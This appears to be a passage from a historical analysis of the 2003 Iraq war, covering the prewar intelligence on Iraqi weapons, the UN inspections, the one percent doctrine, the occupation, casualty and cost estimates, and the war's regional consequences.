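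Some critics wanted to rule out an attack unless Saddam actually obtained a nuclear weapon. Cheney answered that waiting would let Saddam grow stronger, that allies would be harder to recruit against a nuclear-armed Iraq, and that the same critics would then call an attack too dangerous. This is the strongest part of the speech, because a war against Iraq would have been far more dangerous once it had a bomb, but the argument works only if Iraq was on its way to getting one.

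Cheney did not think inspectors could settle the question, and he said renewed inspections could bring "false comfort". Before the 1991 war, he recalled, American analysts had told him Saddam was at least five years from a bomb, and afterwards they learned that he might have been within a year of one. In 1995 UN inspectors were close to declaring some of Iraq's programmes shut down when Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected. Within days the inspectors were reading weapons documents that had been hidden on a chicken farm.

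He also cited Kamil as a source for the claim that Saddam had resumed his nuclear programme. But Kamil was dead by early 1996, and the intelligence agencies thought that the programme had not restarted until around the end of 1998.

### What the intelligence agencies concluded

In September 2002, with the debate over war already under way, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, as the Senate Intelligence Committee recorded in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. Such an estimate is the joint judgement of all the American intelligence agencies, which had never before written one on this subject. They finished it at the start of October.

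In the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), US intelligence agencies state that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them believed it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They judged that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but could build one within a year if it bought enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium abroad. They had only moderate confidence in their forecast that it would otherwise probably need until 2007 to 2009.

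The main evidence for a nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy metal tubes. In early 2001 the intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and later that year they obtained a shipment. Such tubes can be used as the rotors of gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium a bomb needs. They can also be used as the bodies of small artillery rockets.

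The CIA argued that the tubes' alloy, cost and very fine manufacturing tolerances went far beyond what a rocket needed. The US Army's experts on conventional weapons agreed, calling the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The Department of Energy, which had the government's centrifuge specialists, disagreed. Its scientists found in April 2001 that the tubes had half the diameter of a centrifuge that Iraq had tested in 1990. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to UN inspectors in 1996.

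The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which Bush appointed to find out what had gone wrong, sets out each agency's position. The table adds the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspected Iraq's nuclear sites in 2002 and 2003.

| Agency | Purpose of the tubes | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes, and the tubes were "compelling evidence" |
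| National Security Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Probably rockets | Yes, on other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Probably rockets | Not shown; at most a limited effort |
| IAEA (March 2003) | Rockets | No evidence or plausible indication of it |

Oddly, the Department of Energy rejected the main evidence but accepted the conclusion. It relied instead on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) highlighted a senior intelligence officer's statement to the commission that this position had "made sense politically". If Energy had also rejected the conclusion, the agency that knew most about nuclear weapons would have opposed the Estimate's most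 important judgement.

The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) criticised the Estimate as a poor way to resolve a technical dispute. A majority of agencies sided with the CIA, but most of them had no special knowledge of centrifuges, so their agreement added little.

As the WMD Commission points out, analysts had moved from showing that the tubes could be used in centrifuges to believing that they were intended for that use. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story. Iraq would have said so whether or not it was true, so its statement was weak evidence either way, and analysts were wrong to treat it as a sign of guilt. After failing to detect Iraq's large nuclear programme before 1991, analysts had begun to read a lack of evidence as proof of good concealment.

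The uranium report was even weaker. A foreign intelligence service had reported that Niger planned to send Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. The agencies mentioned the report in the body of the Estimate, said they could not confirm any purchase, and left it out of their key judgements. The State Department's analysts called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious". Iraq already had about 500 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA checked every year, but it lacked a way to enrich uranium, so the tubes mattered much more.

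The IAEA resolved both questions shortly before the war. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, explained to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, why Iraq had specified such fine tolerances for its aluminium tubes. Iraqi engineers had copied a few imported rockets before 1987 but failed to make good ones, and a series of committees had then changed the specifications. Inspectors had design papers, purchase records and committee minutes documenting this history. They had also compared the Niger documents with real correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that the form, contents and signatures were not authentic.

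### What leaders told the public

Bush spoke in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002, days after the Estimate and in the week of the vote in Congress. In *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio*, Bush (2002) described the tubes as equipment "needed for gas centrifuges". He did not mention that two agencies disagreed. He said, as the Estimate had, that Iraq could have a bomb in less than a year if it obtained enough highly enriched uranium, but he left out the Estimate's more likely date of 2007 to 2009. He said Americans could not wait for proof because the smoking gun "could come in the form of a mushroom cloud".

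His advisers made stronger claims. Condoleezza Rice had said on television in September that the tubes were suitable only for nuclear weapons programmes. On 16 March 2003, four days before the invasion, Cheney said of Saddam, "We believe he has, in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons" (quoted in AlterNet's *We Told You So*, 2005). No American agency believed this, and Cheney later said he had misspoken.

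The gap was just as wide on terrorism. Bush warned that Iraq could decide "on any given day" to give a chemical or biological weapon to terrorists. In the *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]*, the agencies wrote that Saddam seemed, for the time being, to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States because he feared giving it a stronger reason for war. They thought he would probably attempt such attacks if he believed an assault on his regime was imminent or unavoidable, and that he might turn to al-Qaeda only if desperate. They had low confidence in all of these judgments, but they leaned towards thinking that an invasion would increase the danger.

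Leaders' statements about chemical and biological weapons mostly matched what analysts told them, but the analysts were wrong. Almost all their information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. By early 2003 some intelligence officers seriously doubted him, but nobody told Colin Powell, who was trying to remove weak material from the speech he gave to the Security Council on 5 February. The speech also included claims from a source whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had officially discredited almost a year earlier.

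In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the leaders' statements with the intelligence they had. A congressional official told the *Los Angeles Times* (*Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*) that the nuclear claims were substantiated "but didn't convey the disagreements within the intelligence community". The committee's Democratic chairman, John D. Rockefeller, was harsher. In a statement reprinted by the GPO, the government's publisher, he accused the administration of presenting intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent".

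The leaders probably did believe that Iraq had the weapons. The CIA's daily reports to the president had alarming headlines and expressed little doubt, and the WMD Commission found that repeated reports from a single source could look like confirmation. The commission also found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. But the CIA did tell senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, so those officials were responsible for the certainty they expressed about them in public.

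Congress authorised the use of force within days of the Cincinnati speech, the House by 296 votes to 133 on 10 October and the Senate by 77 to 23 the next day. The resolution let Bush decide whether force was necessary. In the speech he had said that approving it did not make war "imminent or unavoidable", and had presented it as a way to put pressure on Iraq.

### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind made the phrase "one per cent doctrine" famous with a 2006 book. He reported that Cheney heard in November 2001 that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, and said the government had to respond to even a 1 per cent chance of this as if it were a certainty. Debs and Monteiro call the invasion of Iraq the "paradigmatic application" of the doctrine.

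To see what it changes, let *p* be the chance of an attack if the government does nothing, *L* the damage the attack would do, and *C* the cost of a war that would remove the danger. Someone who weighs risks in the usual way goes to war only if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

The doctrine treats *p* as 1, so that war is justified whenever *L* > *C*. Suppose that the war would cost $100 billion and the attack $2 trillion. If the chance of attack is 1 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is $20 billion, and the usual calculation rejects a war that costs five times as much. The doctrine supports the war, because it would spend $100 billion to prevent a loss of $2 trillion. At the same 1 per cent chance, the usual calculation also supports war if the attack would cost more than $10 trillion, so the doctrine changes the decision only for attacks that would cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion.

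A government that follows this rule has little use for better intelligence, because it would make the same decision even if analysts cut their estimate from 60 per cent to 2 per cent. Inspectors cannot help much either, because no search of a large country can completely rule out a hidden programme. ElBaradei acknowledged on 7 March that any verification involves some uncertainty.

The rule also leads to contradictory conclusions. If the government also treats a 1 per cent chance that an invasion will provoke an attack as a certainty, it must not invade.

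The doctrine responds to a real problem. According to Debs and Monteiro, the attacks of 11 September had destroyed the administration's trust that its agencies would notice a threat in time. A government in that position has reason to leave a margin for error, although multiplying a risk by a hundred is an extreme one. In the case of Iraq, the doctrine fits the fear that Saddam would give a weapon to terrorists, which was a remote possibility, better than it fits the rest of the argument. Officials were already nearly sure that he had chemical and biological weapons.

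### What the inspectors found

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002. The resolution gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, ordered a full declaration of its weapons within thirty days, and warned of "serious consequences". The Council did not say what these were or who would decide on them. Inspectors began work on 27 November. The IAEA covered nuclear matters, and a new UN commission, UNMOVIC, covered missiles and chemical and biological weapons. On 7 December Iraq declared that it had no banned weapons, but gave no new documents to prove it.

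Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNMOVIC, reported on 27 January 2003 that Iraq had let his teams into every site they wanted to see, with only one delay. According to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003), he was less satisfied with what Iraq had told them. ElBaradei, whose inspectors had by then made 139 visits, asked for a few more months, which he called "a valuable investment in peace" (UN News, 2003).

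By 7 March Iraq was cooperating more with the inspectors. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Council that Iraq had so far destroyed 34 of its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which flew further than the UN allowed. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks", he said. His teams had looked for mobile laboratories and underground factories and had found neither. Iraqis were digging up bombs that they said they had destroyed in 1991, so that inspectors could count them. Blix would not call this the "immediate" cooperation that the Council had demanded. He estimated that the remaining work would take months and that monitoring would have to continue afterwards.

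ElBaradei was firmer, saying that after 218 inspections at 141 sites he had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. Iraqi industry had decayed since the 1980s, skilled workers had left, and none of the magnets Iraq had declared would work directly in a centrifuge. So by 7 March the inspectors had answered the main nuclear arguments of October 2002.

Supporters of the war could reply that Iraq was cooperating only because an army was gathering on its border. Blix thought that "strong outside pressure" might explain why his inspectors had so much less trouble than their predecessors. The United States could not keep a large invasion force waiting forever, and Saddam might have gone back to obstruction once it left. This is a reasonable argument for setting Iraq a deadline, but a weaker one for going to war two weeks later, when the inspectors were asking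 for months more and the evidence for a nuclear programme was being discredited.

### What the administration expected the war to cost

Official estimates of the war's cost were low. In September 2002 Bush's economic adviser Lawrence Lindsey suggested $100 billion to $200 billion. The White House distanced itself from the figure, and in December the budget director, Mitch Daniels, spoke of $50 billion to $60 billion. Outside the government, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that the war could cost from about $100 billion, if it was short and went well, to almost $2 trillion over ten years if it went badly.

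Officials also disagreed widely about how many troops were needed. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, told senators in February 2003 that an occupation would need "several hundred thousand soldiers". Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, called that "wildly off the mark". Rumsfeld thought the fighting might last six days or six weeks, and doubted it would last six months.

The military slides that Battle and Blanton obtained show the thinking behind these hopes. In August 2002 the planners expected the phase after the fighting to last "months" and expected only 5,000 American troops to remain in Iraq by December 2006. They assumed a credible provisional government would exist by the day of the invasion and Iraqi soldiers would stay in their barracks. A 1999 war game had suggested that even 400,000 troops might not be enough to keep order.

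War and Decision's *Selected documents on Post-War Planning for Iraq* lists Pentagon studies on the occupation, covering public order, a transitional authority and the rebuilding of the Iraqi army. These studies never became a settled plan. Unredacted's *Rumsfeld Confirms Archive Analysis* (2011) notes that Rumsfeld later argued that detailed planning for Iraq after Saddam would have done harm. His talking points of November 2001 had called for a provisional government, but the Pentagon ended up ruling Iraq directly.

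Some officials had counted on Iraqi exiles. The exile leader Ahmad Chalabi promised a force of volunteers who would fight alongside the Americans and make the new government visibly Iraqi. Opposition groups put forward 6,000 names, and the army budgeted $63.5 million to train them. Ninety-five recruits arrived at the training camp in Hungary, and 73 finished the course.

The small force was also poorly suited to the war's stated purpose. The journalist Michael Gordon and the retired general Bernard Trainor, whom Battle and Blanton quote, pointed out that it was far too small to guard Iraq's borders and the hundreds of suspected weapons sites. If the weapons had existed, looters or terrorists could have carried them off during the invasion. The administration had done little to prevent this, even though it was willing to go to war over a small chance of it happening.

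### Saddam's calculations

Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, mostly in 1991. Saddam failed to prove this, in part because he no longer could, at least not quickly. His government had destroyed many of the weapons in secret, without inspectors present, and in 2003 it could give Blix the names of people who had taken part but few records of the quantities. According to the WMD Commission, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to give up the weapons. Captured records and interviews with Iraqi commanders show that many generals learned only in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons to defend them.

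Saddam also saw some benefit in the doubt about whether he still had banned weapons. American investigators concluded after the war that he had wanted Iran, Israel and his enemies at home to think he might. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988 and had used chemical weapons to hold back Iran's larger army. Saddam told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about the American reaction to his keeping inspectors out. He was a prisoner facing trial and had reasons to present himself as his country's defender, but his fear of Iran was plausible.

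In late 2002 Saddam told the United Nations that he had no weapons of mass destruction and let the inspectors in, but he did not give the complete and early account that might have convinced them. Even his efforts to comply could look like deception. Colin Powell played the Security Council a recording of two Iraqi officers discussing the removal of the words "nerve agents" from their radio instructions, and presented it as evidence of concealment. The American military team that later studied Iraq's captured records concluded that the officers were clearing out leftovers from the old programmes, as Saddam had ordered.

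Saddam did not expect an invasion that would reach Baghdad. According to Debs and Monteiro, he hoped that France or Russia would stop the Americans and, if that failed, that his army could kill enough of them to turn the American public against the war. Tariq Aziz, his long-serving minister, told interviewers after the war that Saddam had relied on France and Russia because their companies had valuable contracts in Iraq. Saddam had told the American ambassador in 1990 that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle.

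Debs and Monteiro consider this risky but not irrational. Saddam's hope for French and Russian help was partly sound, since both countries opposed the war at the United Nations, but neither was going to fight for him. His expectation of heavy American casualties is harder to defend, because in 1991 a much larger Iraqi army had killed fewer than 150 Americans in battle.

Complete openness would probably not have saved Saddam. In Cincinnati, Bush had offered to let Iraq avoid war by disarming, ending its support for terrorism and stopping its persecution of its people. But in the same passage he called regime change "the only certain means of removing a great danger". As in the 1990s, Saddam could not be sure that disarming would save him, and if it did not, he might need others to believe he had weapons.

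### March 2003

The Security Council was still divided after the inspectors' reports of 7 March. Some members wanted to give the inspectors more time, while others insisted, in the words of a United Nations (2003) summary, that Iraq had "not made strategic decision to comply". The United States and Britain could not get enough votes for a second resolution and stopped seeking one on 17 March. That evening Bush gave Saddam and his sons forty-eight hours to leave Iraq.

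The final demand, then, was for Saddam's departure. No amount of cooperation with the inspectors could now meet it, and he refused.

The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March. Early on 20 March in Baghdad (late on 19 March in Washington), American aircraft and missiles hit a compound called Dora Farms, where the CIA believed Saddam was spending the night. He was not there, and the ground invasion went ahead.

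## What the invasion found, cost and changed, 2003–2011

American troops took central Baghdad on 9 April 2003, three weeks after the ground war began, and President Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May. The search for Iraq's weapons lasted until the autumn of 2004 and found no stockpiles. American troops stayed in the country until December 2011.

### What the searchers found

The Iraq Survey Group, a mostly American team of weapons specialists, could search anywhere in occupied Iraq. Its first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that it had found remnants of old programmes, including a network of hidden laboratories, but no weapons and no evidence of current programmes, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. Kay resigned in January 2004, and Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector, finished the work.

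Duelfer's key findings, which open with *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), were that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had decayed since. Iraq had also destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and the searchers found only a few old, abandoned shells. Iraq kept its biological programme until about 1995, expanding the main production plant between 1992 and 1994. It gave up the programme when the economy was at its weakest and discovery would have ruined any chance of ending sanctions. Only the missiles clearly broke the UN's rules. Besides the Al Samoud 2, Iraq had designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, though none of these had reached production.

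The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told senators he could not rule out hidden leftovers or a transfer of material abroad, but thought both unlikely.

Supporters of the war pointed to the investigators' finding that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. He planned to start with missiles and battlefield chemical weapons and work gradually towards a nuclear capability. Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. Sanctions were also failing. Iraq had earned more than $11 billion outside the UN's control, about two-thirds of it through trade agreements with other governments, and the investigators judged that by the end of 1999 it was close to escaping sanctions in practice.

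The evidence about Saddam's intentions was thinner than the evidence about his weapons. He had no written plan for rebuilding them and no staff working on one. His lieutenants inferred the goal from his occasional remarks and told American interrogators about it as prisoners worried about prosecution.

Even if Saddam did intend to rearm, he was years from a nuclear weapon and could not start building one until sanctions had collapsed. After Duelfer reported, Tony Blair turned to Saddam's intentions to defend the war, telling Parliament that Saddam had kept "the intent and the capability". Chilcot (2016), in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, the summary of Britain's seven-year official inquiry, objected that Blair had given a different explanation before the war, when he described an existing threat. British intelligence had advised Blair that Iraq could not develop a nuclear weapon while sanctions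 remained effective. That advice was a reason to repair the sanctions, and Chilcot concluded that containment "could have been adapted and continued for some time".

### How the analysts went wrong

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the October 2002 Estimate with the raw reporting behind it. The committee unanimously found that most of the Estimate's major judgements either overstated that reporting or were unsupported by it. Most of what analysts knew about Iraq's weapons dated from before the 1991 war. They had come to rely on UN inspectors, and after the inspectors left in 1998, the CIA had no human sources of its own inside Iraq reporting on weapons.

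Analysts assumed that Iraq would restart its weapons programmes once the inspectors had gone, and they looked for signs that it had. The CIA asked its spies where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but never whether Iraq had any. When an informant denied that the weapons existed, officers assumed that he was lying or did not know. They argued that Iraq would buy equipment through front companies only if it had something to hide, but Iraq bought legal goods the same way, partly because it was faster and partly because Iraqi officials could take a cut.

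New evidence didn't change this belief. The Estimate had named a vaccine institute at Amiriyah as a biological weapons site. When UN inspectors visited it in late 2002 and found no weapons work, American analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience. No outside experts reviewed the Estimate. A senior official told the committee that they would only have been an "amen chorus", which may well be true, since so many people shared the assumption.

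The WMD Commission (2005), also known as the Robb-Silberman commission, told Bush that his intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Its case study shows how hard it was to forecast a power shift that nobody could observe. In 1997 the agencies estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb, but the commission noted that they could not say whether that period had already begun. Iraq could therefore have been close to having the material, if the period had begun in 1991, or not yet working towards it, in which case there was no shift to prevent.

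Some error was excusable, given Saddam's record and his secrecy, and other countries' intelligence services made the same mistake. The commission accepted that suspicion was reasonable but thought the agencies should have admitted how little they knew. That seems the right standard. An estimate that Iraq probably had some old chemical weapons, and that there was no good evidence of a nuclear programme, would still have been partly wrong, but it would have made a much weaker case for invasion.

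### Political pressure

None of the inquiries found that politicians had ordered analysts to change their conclusions, and the Senate committee and the WMD Commission both said so explicitly. In Britain, Chilcot's inquiry found that the prime minister's office had not improperly influenced the text of the government's September 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *Chilcot report*. But the inquiry criticised Blair's foreword, which said the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The intelligence had not established this, and Chilcot thought Britain's senior intelligence committee should have told Blair so.

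These findings are narrower than they sound. The commission had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence, as its co-chairman Laurence Silberman acknowledged in The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*. The Senate committee postponed that question to a second inquiry, and the White House refused to let the committee see the president's daily briefings. The evidence that nobody had distorted the analysis came largely from the analysts, who would have had to admit distorting their own work to say otherwise.

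Three Democrats on the committee disagreed with the majority on this point. One of them, John D. Rockefeller, said in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004) that senators remained divided over whether the administration had pressed the agencies towards "predetermined conclusions". The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) noted that the estimates had hardened suddenly in 2002, which it took as a sign, but not proof, of political influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also highlighted the case of a chemical weapons analyst whose managers forced him out of the CIA's weapons centre after he asked for a reassessment. The commission had classed this as bad management.

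The Nation's *WMD Commission Stonewalls* quotes the commission's concession that analysts had worked in surroundings that "did not encourage skepticism", which is probably the best description. Vice President Cheney had declared in August 2002, weeks before anyone asked for the Estimate, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, so analysts knew which conclusion would be welcome without being ordered to reach it. Because his declaration came before the Estimate, the Estimate's errors cannot have first persuaded the administration to go to war, though they helped it to persuade Congress.

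### The occupation

The Iraqi state collapsed during the invasion, although the planners had counted on taking it over in working order. The police went home and looters stripped the ministries. Iraq's interim government later reported that about 340 tonnes of high explosive, which UN inspectors had sealed before the war, had disappeared from the al-Qaqaa arms complex.

In May 2003 L. Paul Bremer, the American diplomat who headed the new Coalition Provisional Authority, issued two orders that shaped the rest of the occupation. The first, on 16 May, removed the four highest ranks of Saddam's Baath Party from public employment and barred every party member from the top three levels of management in ministries, hospitals and universities. Tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, including many teachers who had joined the party to get work. The second, on 23 May, dissolved the army and the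 other security forces. This left about 385,000 members of the armed forces alone unemployed. Most were trained to fight, and many had kept their weapons. Bremer's officials began paying them a small stipend only after weeks of protests.

Walter Slocombe, Bremer's adviser on defence and later a member of the WMD Commission, argued that there was no army left to dissolve, because the conscripts had deserted and looters had wrecked the barracks. He also thought that Shia and Kurdish Iraqis would not have tolerated the return of an officer corps dominated by Sunni Arabs. Both arguments have some merit, but just before the invasion Bush had approved a plan to keep much of the army, and American officers in Baghdad were already discussing its recall with Iraqi generals. The order to dissolve the army gave a grievance to men who might have been recalled. Some armed resistance was likely anyway,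 since Sunni Arabs, about a fifth of the population, were losing control of the state.

An insurgency was under way by the summer of 2003. In August a truck bomb at the UN's Baghdad headquarters killed 22 people, including the UN envoy, Sergio Vieira de Mello. Al-Qaeda, which had played almost no part in Saddam's Iraq, built a branch there that attacked Shia civilians to start a sectarian war. It largely succeeded after February 2006, when bombers destroyed the dome of a Shia shrine in Samarra. Militias and death squads then drove Sunnis and Shia out of each other's neighbourhoods.

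In December 2006, more than 130,000 American troops were in Iraq; pre-war planners had expected only 5,000 to remain by then. Bush sent about 30,000 more in 2007, bringing the total to around 170,000, and violence fell sharply within a year. In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro (2012) compared the timing of the decline across districts and concluded that the reinforcements had worked only in combination with the Sunni tribes' decision to turn against al-Qaeda.

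British forces, who ran the south-east, did no better. By 2007 they could no longer challenge the militias in Basra, and they agreed to release detainees if one militia stopped attacking them, which Chilcot called humiliating. His inquiry found that officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal conflict, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity before the invasion, although Blair had testified that nobody could have foreseen such difficulties.

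### The dead

The war killed almost 4,500 American and 179 British service members, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). About 140 of the Americans died before Bush's announcement on 1 May 2003. Nobody knows how many Iraqis died, and estimates differ mainly because researchers counted in different ways.

The volunteer project Iraq Body Count adds up individual deaths from press, hospital and morgue reports, which gives a firm minimum but misses deaths that nobody reported. The estimates in three other studies come from interviews with a sample of households about deaths in the family, scaled up to the whole population: *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham and colleagues, 2006), *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006* (Iraq Family Health Survey Study Group, 2008) and *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian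 and colleagues, 2013). Two of these surveys estimated excess deaths, meaning all deaths beyond the number expected at the pre-war death rate, so their totals include people who died because hospitals or water supplies had failed.

| Source | Method | Period, from March 2003 | Estimate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Tally of documented deaths | To December 2011 | About 114,000 civilians; 162,000 with combatants |
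| Iraq Family Health Survey | 9,345 households | To June 2006 | 151,000 violent deaths (104,000–223,000) |
| Burnham and colleagues | 1,849 households | To July 2006 | 655,000 excess deaths (393,000–943,000) |
| Hagopian and colleagues | 2,000 households | To June 2011 | 405,000 excess deaths (48,000–751,000) |

Burnham's team attributed about 600,000 of the deaths in its estimate to violence, four times as many as the Family Health Survey found over almost the same period. The Family Health Survey is the safer guide because its sample was five times larger. The main American association of opinion researchers also censured Burnham for refusing to disclose details of his methods. However, the Family Health Survey's interviewers could not reach some of the most violent areas, so its researchers had to estimate deaths there from press counts.

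The Family Health Survey stopped just before the worst year of the civil war. Until then it found about three deaths for every one that Iraq Body Count recorded. If that ratio held until 2011, violence killed roughly 350,000 Iraqis, but the ratio may have changed if reporting improved or worsened. Chilcot's figure of at least 150,000 deaths by July 2009 is therefore cautious, and he said the true number was probably much higher.

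Chilcot also counted more than a million displaced people. The UN refugee agency put the number above four million in 2007, about half of them abroad, but its total included people who had fled under Saddam.

### The bill

By 2011 Congress had provided about $806 billion for the war, according to Amy Belasco's Congressional Research Service report, *The Cost of Iraq, Afghanistan, and Other Global War on Terror Operations Since 9/11*. That figure covers military operations, aid, embassies and some care for veterans. The Costs of War project at Brown University (2013) reached $1.7 trillion by adding interest on the money borrowed and the war's effect on the Pentagon's ordinary budget. It estimated that veterans' benefits would add another $490 billion. *The Three Trillion Dollar War* (Stiglitz and Bilmes, 2008) also counted the damage to the American economy, which is much harder to measure.

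Even the lowest of these totals is more than thirteen times the White House's pre-war figure of $50 billion to $60 billion. William Nordhaus came much closer in 2002, which shows that a war on this scale was foreseeable. His worst case of almost $2 trillion included about $755 billion for fighting, occupation, rebuilding and aid over ten years. The rest came from higher oil prices and slower growth.

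The error matters to the preventive argument because it changes how likely an attack must be to justify a war. Suppose, as before, that an attack would cost $2 trillion. A war costing $100 billion is worth fighting if the chance of the attack is above 5 per cent. If the war costs $800 billion, the chance must be above 40 per cent. This calculation includes only American money, not the dead on both sides, and it assumes that the danger exists and that the war removes it.

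### Power and alignment in the region

Monteiro thinks the United States wanted a weaker Iraq and a friendlier alignment, and it clearly got the first. Iraq had invaded two neighbours and fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the previous 25 years, and after 2003 it could do neither. American and British aircraft stopped patrolling the no-fly zones, and Washington withdrew nearly all its forces from Saudi Arabia, where their presence had been one of al-Qaeda's main complaints. Saddam could no longer rearm. But the invasion could not destroy weapons that Iraq had already given up, and Iraq's army was already much weaker in 2003 than in 1990. The United States therefore mainly gained certainty about Iraq's future, with the expense and loss it might have accepted to remove a present threat.

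The invasion had mixed success in aligning Iraq with the United States. Iraq's new leaders won competitive elections, bought American tanks and fighter aircraft, and signed a long-term cooperation agreement with the United States in 2008. But a second agreement that year required American troops to leave by the end of 2011 and barred them from using Iraq to attack other countries, a clause that protected Iran in particular. Talks on keeping a smaller force collapsed in 2011 because Iraqi politicians would not grant American soldiers immunity from Iraqi law. The government that the invasion had brought to power was therefore not very accommodating, though it was still much friendlier to the United States than Saddam's had been.

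Iran gained the most from the invasion. By overthrowing Saddam, the United States removed the Arab government most determined to resist Iran. The Iraq Survey Group found that senior officials in that government had all regarded Iran as Iraq's main enemy in the region. The Shia parties that won Iraq's elections included one that exiles had founded in Tehran, and its militia had fought on Iran's side in the 1980s. Nouri al-Maliki, prime minister from 2006, had spent part of his exile in Iran. When he lost his lead in the 2010 election, Iranian officials helped assemble the coalition that kept him in office.

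Iran also used Iraq to hurt the United States directly. The Pentagon later attributed at least 603 American deaths there to Iranian-backed militias, about one in six of those killed by hostile action. The American army's own history, *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* (2019), edited by Joel Rayburn and Frank Sobchak, concluded that "an emboldened and expansionist Iran appears to be the only victor".

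This verdict is slightly overstated. Iranian influence had limits, as Maliki showed in 2008 when he sent the army against Shia militias in Basra. Iran also gained from the American overthrow of the Taliban, its enemy to the east, and from high oil prices. Sanctions had already been weakening Iraq as a counterweight to Iran for twelve years before the invasion. But it is hard to name an American gain in the region as large as Iran's.

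The war also eroded the military superiority that had made it possible. By 2007 American soldiers were serving fifteen-month tours in Iraq, and Admiral Michael Mullen, the country's senior military officer, told Congress that in Afghanistan the United States did what it could and in Iraq it did what it must. Britain could not properly equip its forces in both countries, and its commanders in Iraq were short of helicopters. In Monteiro's theory, such a war leaves the sole great power less able to manage other crises, so offensive dominance can reduce the influence it was meant to increase.

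Jackson (2026), in *An Unlearned Lesson*, counts the efforts to remove Saddam among five Middle Eastern attempts at regime change that failed in the long term, and thinks leaders in all five overestimated what military power could achieve politically. The gap between military and political results was unusually clear in Iraq because the invasion went so well. The United States defeated Iraq's army in three weeks, but that victory gave it little control over whom Iraqis would vote for or which neighbour their leaders would turn to.

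### North Korea, Iran and Libya

Monteiro argues that a war meant to stop dangerous weapons from spreading instead led other recalcitrant minor powers to speed up their own programmes. Bush had named Iran and North Korea alongside Iraq as an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and both could see that Iraq had then been invaded. According to the theory, they also had an opportunity to speed up their programmes, since an army busy occupying one country is less able to invade another.

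North Korea seems at first to be the best example of a state that saw the war as a reason not to disarm. Two weeks after the fall of Baghdad, North Korean officials told American diplomats that their country had nuclear weapons. That month, its foreign ministry said the Iraq War had shown that disarming under inspection invites an attack rather than preventing one.

But North Korea had made its main moves before the invasion. In October 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and in November the United States and its partners suspended the fuel oil they had been supplying under the 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium programme. North Korea expelled inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted its reactor in February. Monteiro also dates North Korea's rush for a deterrent to the American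 change of strategy in late 2001, which fits this sequence better than the invasion does. The war may have hastened later work on a programme that was already decades old, including the extraction of plutonium for the bomb North Korea tested in October 2006. North Korean officials may also have used Iraq to justify something they meant to do anyway.

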